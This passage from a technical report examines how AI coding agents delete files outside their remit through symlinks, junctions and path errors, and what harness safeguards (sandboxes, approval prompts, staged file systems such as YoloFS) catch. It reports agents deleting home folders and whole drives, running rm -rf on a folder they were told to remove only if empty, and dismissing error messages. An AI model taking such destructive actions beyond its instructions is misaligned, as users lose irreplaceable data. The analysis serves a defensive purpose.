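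Links may have contributed to other deletions without anyone noticing. In one report, the Codex app for Windows deleted more than 370 GB of files outside the project folder, and at least eight other users described similar losses. In another, Claude Code deleted the files in a home folder, and the logs didn't capture the exact command. Junctions or symlinks could explain some of these losses, but so could a wrong path, and the summaries don't show which was the cause.

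There seems to be no well-documented case of an agent destroying a symlink's target on Linux or macOS. One likely reason is that agents there mostly delete with `rm`, which doesn't follow the links it finds inside a folder. To destroy the target, the agent would have to add a slash to the link's name, use a wildcard or write a faulty script. Such losses may also go unrecognized because users forget the link and think the agent deleted the wrong folder.

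The most closely related case in the collection involves iCloud, Apple's online drive, which can keep a file online and leave only a placeholder on the computer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, copied a set of 0-byte placeholders and then deleted the originals with `rm -rf`. The user lost 110 legal documents. A placeholder isn't a link, so `test -L` wouldn't have detected the problem, but a total size of zero for 110 documents should have been a clear warning.

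### Path errors that a link check would miss

In December 2025 Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's own explanation, which includes the command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three arguments are project folders. The last is the user's entire home folder. No link was involved, and testing each path for one would have given four correct and useless answers. Printing the arguments after the shell has expanded them would have revealed the problem:

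```
$ printf '%s\n' tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
tests/
patches/
plan/
/Users/ana/
```

On Windows, several similar losses came from how paths were quoted. In *Agent Shell*, a bug report on the forum for the code editor Cursor, a user reports that Cursor's agent ran `rmdir /s /q` on a path written like `"D:\path\folder\"`. The user says that the backslash before the closing quotation mark kept that mark from ending the path, and that the command then deleted files across the whole `D:` drive.

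Because of `/q`, only failed deletions printed messages. The messages listed folders at the top of the drive, well outside the target, but the agent treated the errors as a harmless problem with the cleanup. The user had a junction from the `AppData` folder to `D:` but ruled it out as the cause.

Another thread on the same forum, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, describes a similar failure. One commenter explained that approval prompts don't help much because the command "looks fine until the path resolves to D:\ root". The thread also links to a report from someone who lost drive `C:` and had to reinstall Windows.

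Zhong and colleagues' collection has more variations. This table combines some of them with the cases above:

| Mistake | What the agent deleted | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A stray `~/` at the end of the command | Most of a Mac | Print the expanded arguments first |
| A file named `~`, written without quotation marks | The home folder | Write `./~` |
| A backslash before the closing quotation mark | Files across drive `D:` | Leave off the last backslash |
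| Square brackets in a PowerShell path, which act as wildcards | Drive `F:` | Use `-LiteralPath` |
| `rm -rf *` in a shell that had lost its place | Files in the main project folder instead of a build folder | Enter the folder and delete in one command |

This section also includes two file losses that Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026. A variable collision caused one, and a mistaken backup folder caused the other.

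An agent can catch most of these mistakes by checking that the path is inside the folder it is allowed to change. The September script would have passed that check, because the old mirror was the right folder to delete and the junctions were inside it. A search for links would have found those junctions, but it would have caught none of the mistakes in the table. An agent therefore needs both checks before a recursive deletion.

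The location check works best inside the program that does the deleting. In the Cursor cases, the agent had apparently chosen the right folder, but the path was damaged before it reached `rmdir`. A separate check beforehand could have approved the correct path without stopping `rmdir` from receiving the damaged one.

Version 2.1.205 of Claude Code addresses both kinds of mistake. Besides the worktree fix, it includes a change to auto mode, in which Claude Code runs many commands without asking. Claude Code now asks before running `rm -rf` on a variable whose value it can't determine. That could prevent some losses from wrong variables, but not losses through a junction inside a correctly named folder.

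### Why there is no failure rate

Zhong and colleagues' collection is the largest source on how agents damage files. They gathered 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026:

| Source | Reports |
|---|---|
| GitHub issues | 205 |
| Social media | 31 |
| Product forums | 25 |
| Blog posts | 18 |
| The US National Vulnerability Database | 11 |

The 290 reports exclude duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. In 158 reports, someone had suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and the remaining 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

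The study's figures on harm come from the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, excluding reports where the relevant detail was unknown. Deletions made up 39%, or about 80 cases at most. Another 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files, and the other 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords.

In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder. This includes damage to system files (15%), damage to users' own files (14%) and leaked secrets (13%). Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable, including some leaked passwords, which nobody can make secret again. Either figure could be higher or lower for deletions alone.

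This evidence does not show how likely an agent is to delete the wrong files. Calculating a rate would require the total number of deletions by agents, including the successful ones that nobody wrote about. Eighty bad deletions would be alarming in 10,000 attempts but very rare in 100 million. The total is unknown, and so is the share of bad deletions that people report.

The collection also can't show which agent is safest. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but both have many users and public issue trackers, and 71% of the reports came from GitHub. An agent whose users complain privately would appear in fewer reports even if it were no safer. Some reports also cover more than one victim, such as the Codex case with eight other users.

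Losses caused by links are even harder to count. One summary in 290 mentions such a deletion, but the summaries are short and many don't give the cause. A user who finds an empty folder may never learn that a junction pointed to it. The collection also ends six months before the September incident. The figure suggests that links account for a small part of what people report, but it can't be used to estimate how often they are to blame.

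### Deleting without looking first

Agents have also deleted ordinary files without checking what they were. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Claude Code to remove a folder only if it was empty. Claude Code ran `rm -rf` on the folder, which held files that existed nowhere else. `rmdir` removes only empty folders, so using it would have met the user's condition without relying on the model's judgment.

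*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of mistake under controlled conditions. Its benchmark has about 7,400 tasks based on 115 real code repositories, and two groups of tasks involve deletion. In the simpler group, the agent gets the path of one file and has to delete it. In the other, a file from an unrelated repository has been added to a folder with two to nine source files. The agent gets only the folder's path and has to work out which file doesn't belong.

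An automatic check then compares the repository before and after the task and marks any file the agent removed without being asked to. The researchers tested four agents. This table gives the file-management results for two of them, smolagents and OpenHands, each with three models. The file-management category also includes tasks about moving code between files.

| Agent and model | Runs with an unrequested deletion | Runs with a reading fault |
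|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 24.0% | 41.5% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 64.0% |
| smolagents, Qwen-Coder-30B | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 16.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands, Qwen-Coder-30B | 8.5% | 55.5% |

When they only had to write code, the same agents and models deleted files unasked in at most 0.5% of runs. But they often removed the wrong files when the task involved reorganizing or deleting files, which is also when an agent is most likely to come across a link.

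Gemini 2.5 Flash in smolagents had the most reading faults in the table but the fewest unrequested deletions, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that the agents deleted the wrong files because they hadn't read them. The measure is also ambiguous, because Do and colleagues count a reading fault both when an agent skips a file it should have inspected and when it opens files it didn't need. Another language model judged from the agent's logs whether a fault had occurred.

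All the models in the table date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The deletion tasks use ordinary repository files, and the researchers' descriptions don't mention links. A similar test for links would be easy to build. It would put a junction to a second folder inside the folder the agent has to delete, and count the files in the second folder after each run.

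## Safeguards in the software that runs the agent

Even with clear instructions, a model can fail to check whether a path is a link. The harness can still catch the mistake, because every tool call passes through it. Claude Code's documentation likewise says that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows.

How much a safeguard helps with links depends on what it examines. It can look at the path as the agent wrote it, at the path after following any links, or at what actually happens to the files. Suppose an agent that should change only `/Desk` runs `rm -r /Desk/reports-link/`, and the slash makes `rm` delete the three files in `/Reports`:

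| Safeguard | What it examines | Effect on this command |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on command text | The written path | Blocks the command only if a rule matches its text |
| Approval prompt | Usually the written path | Helps only if the user knows about the link and notices the slash |
| Path rules for built-in file tools | The written path and, in some harnesses, the resolved path | Usually none, because `rm` is a shell command |
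| Sandbox | The actual effect, as it happens | Blocks the deletions if `/Reports` is outside the writable area |
| Dedicated deletion tool | The link itself and its real parent folder | Removes only the link, if the agent uses the tool instead of `rm` |
| Staged changes | The actual effect, afterwards | Lets the command run but keeps the real files until the user agrees |

### Why a command's text doesn't show its effect

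Many harnesses compare each shell command with a list of patterns and then allow it, block it or ask the user. But a command's effect also depends on what is on the disk. The same command, `rm -r /work/task/data/tmp`, deletes a temporary folder in the worktree if `data` is a folder, and a shared one if `data` is a link.

A command that starts a script, such as `./clean.sh`, reveals even less. It doesn't show which files the script deletes or whether the script follows junctions, so a filter would have had little chance of recognizing a script like the one in the September 2026 incident.

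Text rules also treat safe and dangerous commands alike. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running any `find` command with `-delete`, even if the user has given general permission for `find`. It therefore asks before running both `find /Desk -type l -delete`, which removes only links, and `find /Desk -type f -delete`, which removes real files. Claude Code's documentation warns that a rule for shell commands "isn't a security boundary around the program".

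These filters are still useful against some common mistakes. Zed's *Tool Permissions* lists built-in rules, which users can't override, that stop the code editor's AI agent from using its terminal tool to run `rm -rf` on the whole file tree, the home folder, the current folder or its parent. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* described a similar check in Claude Code, which asked before deleting the whole file tree or the home folder even if the user had turned prompts off. Such rules are meant for mistakes like the stray `~/` that deleted most of a user's Mac. They don't help with `reports-link`, because the name doesn't show where the link leads.

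### Permission rules for a link and its target

Claude Code handles links more carefully when the model uses its built-in tools for reading and editing files. If a requested path goes through a symlink or a Windows junction, Claude Code checks both that path and the file it leads to:

- A rule that allows access applies only if both paths match. Permission to edit `/work/task` doesn't cover a file that a link in that folder leads to in `/srv/data`.
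- A rule that denies access applies if either path matches. If the user has blocked `/srv/data`, the agent can't reach it through a link in the worktree.

Claude Code's file tools reject a request if Claude Code can't work out where the path leads, for instance because its links form a loop. When the tools open an approved file, they confirm that the path still leads to the same place, in case it changed after it was checked. If the path is itself a symlink, the editing tools reject the write and direct the model to the target.

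This protection mostly doesn't cover deletion. According to a comparison of six harnesses by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code's built-in tools can read, search and edit files but not delete them. The model therefore deletes with shell commands, which Claude Code checks mainly by their text. Claude Code's rules for links cover reads and writes, but its documentation doesn't explain whether removing a link counts as a write.

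According to Anthropic, when an agent works in a worktree, Claude Code blocks edits to files in the main copy of the repository and shell commands whose working folder resolves to the main copy. This would stop an agent that entered the main copy through a link from deleting anything there. The checks cover a command's working folder and its use of Git, but they do not cover every path the command might delete.

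Zed has a deletion tool, `delete_path`. The user's rules for it match the path as the agent gave it, so a rule that protects `/etc` wouldn't match the name of a link to `/etc`. To make up for this, since the commit *agent*, Zed separately checks whether a link leads outside the project. If it does, Zed asks for permission and shows the real location in the prompt.

Removing a link to an outside folder is harmless, but a prompt that names the folder makes it sound as if Zed is about to delete the folder itself. Zed's tests don't show what happens after the user agrees, because they use a simulated file system that can't delete links.

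Before removing a link, the harness should resolve only the link's parent folder to check whether the link is inside the permitted folder. Course slides from UT Austin give the common advice to follow all links in a path before this check, since "the name is inside /repo; the object is outside it." That advice is right for reading a file but not for removing a link.

### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

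An approval prompt usually shows the command, so the user has about as much information as a text filter does. For `rm -r /Desk/reports-link/`, a better prompt would read, "This will delete three files in `/Reports`."

Some approval prompts are hard to read. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a script of several commands that included its own error messages. The longest command Codex wrote in their tests was 330 characters. Codex also offered not to ask again, and accepting would have approved every later use of `sed -i`, which edits files in place.

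On Linux and macOS, if a user permanently approves a command in Claude Code, the approval applies to later sessions anywhere in the repository, including its other worktrees. A cleanup script approved in one worktree, where it was harmless, could delete shared data in another worktree where someone has linked a folder to that data.

People also stop reading frequent prompts. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" and gives it as one reason to use a sandbox instead. According to Zhong and colleagues, some users turn prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 80 of the 290 reports they studied, actions that ran without individual approval contributed to the problem, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. People rarely report the prompts that worked, so these counts don't show how often prompts prevent a loss.

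Codex can send approval requests to a second AI agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this reviewer checks for destructive actions and other risks. It denies the riskiest actions and allows other high-risk ones only with enough evidence that the user authorized them. If the review fails or times out, Codex doesn't run the action. This spares the user some prompts, but the reviewer checks only requests that already need approval, so a deletion inside the sandbox goes ahead without review.

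### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can do. According to Anthropic, the limits also apply to any scripts and programs the command starts. The operating system enforces them, so they apply however the path is written. In the `rm` example, the system follows `reports-link` to `/Reports` and blocks the deletion of the files because the command isn't allowed to change that folder.

By default, Codex can write only in the current workspace and temporary folders such as `/tmp`. It also makes the workspace's `.git` folder read-only. In a worktree, `.git` is a file that points to the real Git folder, and Codex protects that folder as well. Many projects would therefore keep their Git history even if a script deleted all their other files.

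A sandbox offers little protection within the writable area. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines three levels of access to a path: `read`, `write` and `deny`. Since `write` includes deletion, a Codex agent that can edit a folder's files can also delete them. In the September incident, a sandbox could have saved the live project if it was outside the writable area, but not if the agent had permission to change both the project and its mirror.

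A larger writable area is more convenient but leaves more link targets unprotected. The settings OpenAI published for its own use of Codex make all of `~/development` writable. If one project there contains a link to another, the sandbox won't stop a deletion that follows the link.

A user can make exceptions for valuable folders. This profile lets Codex change everything in the workspace except a folder called `live`:

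```toml
default_permissions = "cleanup"

[permissions.cleanup]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.cleanup.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"live" = "read"
```

An agent could then delete a test copy but not delete `live` through a link in the copy. Permission profiles are still in beta. On Windows, the weaker of Codex's two sandboxes can't enforce every exception of this kind, and Codex rejects policies that the sandbox can't enforce.

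Sandboxes don't cover everything an agent can do, either. Claude Code's is off by default. Zed's applies only to its terminal and web-fetching tools, so `delete_path` runs outside it. Codex's profiles don't govern connections to online services such as cloud drives. Codex always asks before calling an online tool whose developers have labeled it destructive, but the user still has to work out whether the request concerns a cloud shortcut or its target.

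The main drawback of sandboxes is that they can block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked test suites, software builds and access to graphics processors. An agent using pnpm's shared package store may need permission to write outside the project to install a package, but that permission also lets it delete packages that other projects use.

Many harnesses respond to a blocked command by offering to run it again without the sandbox. This is dangerous when the command involves a link. If the sandbox has just stopped `rm -r /Desk/reports-link/` from deleting the link's target, `/Reports`, a user who sees only the command may think the sandbox blocked harmless tidying, and approve the rerun. The harness should show which path the sandbox protected.

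Users may also switch protection off altogether. In one of the reports, someone disabled Cursor's delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### A dedicated deletion tool

Instead of judging whatever deletion code the model writes, a harness can provide its own. A tool for removing symlinks on Linux and macOS needs only a few lines of Python:

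```python
import os

def remove_link(parent, name, expected):  # parent is an open folder handle
    if "/" in name:
        raise ValueError("name must be a plain name")
    stored = os.readlink(name, dir_fd=parent)  # fails if name isn't a symlink
    if stored != expected:
        raise RuntimeError("the link now leads somewhere else")
    os.unlink(name, dir_fd=parent)
    return f"Removed the link {name}, which led to {stored}"
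```

The tool has no option to follow links, and it rejects a name that ends in a slash. The harness should open the parent folder itself after checking that the agent may change it. `expected` is the path the link stored when the user approved the removal, so the tool refuses to remove the link if someone has redirected it since then. The message is an accurate report that the agent can pass on. A Windows version would also have to recognize junctions.

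Such a tool helps only if the agent uses it. Most harnesses also give the agent a shell, where rules for built-in tools don't apply. Zhong and colleagues found that this gap was a factor in 77 of their 290 reports. A deletion tool therefore works best together with a sandbox that limits what shell commands can delete.

### How YoloFS stages a deletion

YoloFS is a Linux file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents. It sits between the agent and the real disk, and it allows mistakes but makes them reversible. Its name refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without asking for approval. The researchers connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

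The agent sees an ordinary set of files, but YoloFS stages the agent's changes, keeping them separate from the real files until the user commits them. For each changed path, YoloFS records whether the agent should see a new version, a file from elsewhere on the disk, or nothing. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS changes the file's entry to "nothing" and adds a line to a journal, but leaves the file itself on the disk.

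After each command, YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent returns to an earlier snapshot, YoloFS rebuilds that state from the journal and keeps the abandoned changes in case going back was a mistake.

YoloFS also controls access by path instead of by command. If a command tries to use a path that the user hasn't decided on, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the name of the program. The user can allow or deny that one access, or set a rule for future ones.

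Suppose an agent working in `/Desk` makes the mistake in the table:

1. The agent runs `rm -r /Desk/reports-link/`. Linux follows the link, and `rm` starts working in `/Reports`.
2. `/Reports` is outside the project, so YoloFS pauses `rm` and asks about that location. If the user says no, the deletion stops here.
3. If the user says yes, or has already allowed changes in `/Reports`, `rm` appears to delete the three files. YoloFS records three deletions but leaves the real files alone.
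4. YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the changes:

```
Deleted: /Reports/budget.txt
Deleted: /Reports/notes.txt
Deleted: /Reports/plan.txt
```

5. The agent expected to remove one link in `/Desk`. If it notices the difference, it returns to the previous snapshot and runs `rm /Desk/reports-link` without the slash.
6. If it doesn't notice, the user sees the same three deletions in the final review and can reject the session's changes. The agent can't commit changes itself.

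Unlike the trash, this works even if the agent used a command that normally deletes files immediately. A sync program running outside YoloFS presumably wouldn't detect the deletions before the review, so it wouldn't copy them to other people's computers.

Staging has disadvantages. Deleting files frees no space until the user commits the deletions, so an agent asked to clear a full disk could think they had failed and delete more. The final review may also be long. In the September incident, it would have listed more than 55,000 deletions, and a user would have needed a summary by folder to see that most were in the live project.

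YoloFS also runs only on Linux, while both public reports of agents deleting files through links come from Windows. Speed is less of a concern, because in a test based on Linux kernel development, YoloFS was about as fast as an ordinary file system, apart from taking 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Whether agents notice the damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether showing agents the effects of their commands helps them correct mistakes. They prepared 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did hidden damage, such as a code-checking command that deleted source files. In three projects, the agent could foresee the damage by reading a single script. In the others, the cause was in a chain of scripts or in a program without source code.

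The researchers ran Claude Code 2.1.45 with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS. They did not warn the agent to look for damage.

With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one of these, it saw that a code formatter had rewritten two source files and deleted two documents. It went back to the previous snapshot, read the script and concluded that this was "not a legitimate formatter". In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage, but the changes remained staged, so the user could still reject them.

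Without YoloFS, Claude Code damaged the real files in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. Copilot CLI 0.0.411, also with Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the same totals. Gemini CLI 0.29.0, with a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, caused damage in nine and failed to run the command in two. Codex 0.101.0, with GPT-5.3-Codex, asked to run the commands outside its sandbox. The researchers didn't count this as preventing harm, because the prompts showed the commands but not their effects.

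In one of the three failures, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment. In the other two, the agent accepted overwritten settings as the expected result of an installation in one case and a repair in the other.

A deletion through a link could look just as normal. If a user asks an agent to delete "the reports folder" and three report files disappear, the result appears to match the request. More encouragingly, the agent corrected a cleanup script that deleted more than it should. But the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short, and none of the 11 tasks was about links. Newer models may also do better.

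A harness could make it easier to distinguish deleting a link from deleting its target by having the agent state the expected effect before a deletion. A program can then compare that statement with the deletions without relying on the model's judgment. For example, "Remove one link in `/Desk`" doesn't match three deletions in `/Reports`.

### Routine tasks that go through links

The second experiment tested whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. Each of its 112 tasks involved one operation, such as reading, copying, moving or deleting a file. Some paths stayed inside the project, some led outside it directly, and some went through a symlink to an outside file or folder.

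| Harness | Symlink tasks completed | All tasks completed | User actions per symlink task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 95% | 99% | 0.8 |
| Claude Code | 95% | 98% | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Copilot | 86% | 96% | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 63% | 75% | 4.2 |

The versions and models were the same as in the first experiment. A "user action" is a prompt that someone has to answer before the agent can continue.

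These percentages are the share of tasks that succeeded, not rates of mistaken deletion. Going by the researchers' list of operations and paths, 22 tasks went through a symlink, only three of them deletions. A result of 95% means one task failed, and it may not have been a deletion. A failure could also mean that the agent did nothing. In most of Gemini's failures, its own access rules blocked paths outside the project, which is inconvenient but protects a link's target.

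The test program approved every request, so Codex's perfect score shows that it could finish the tasks with a cooperative user. The score doesn't show whether a prompt would have stopped a bad deletion, so Codex isn't necessarily the safest. Codex also averaged 2.4 tool calls per symlink task, compared with 1.1 for Claude Code with YoloFS, because it often tried a command in the sandbox first and then ran it again outside.

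YoloFS averaged 0.4 user actions per task overall, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. It needed fewer because it didn't prompt the user about work inside the project, and one answer about an outside path covered every later command that used that path. This is risky with links, because a user who allows all access to `/Reports` so that the agent can read a budget won't see another prompt if the agent deletes the folder's contents. YoloFS's `write-ask` setting lets the agent read a folder but prompts the user again before the agent changes anything there.
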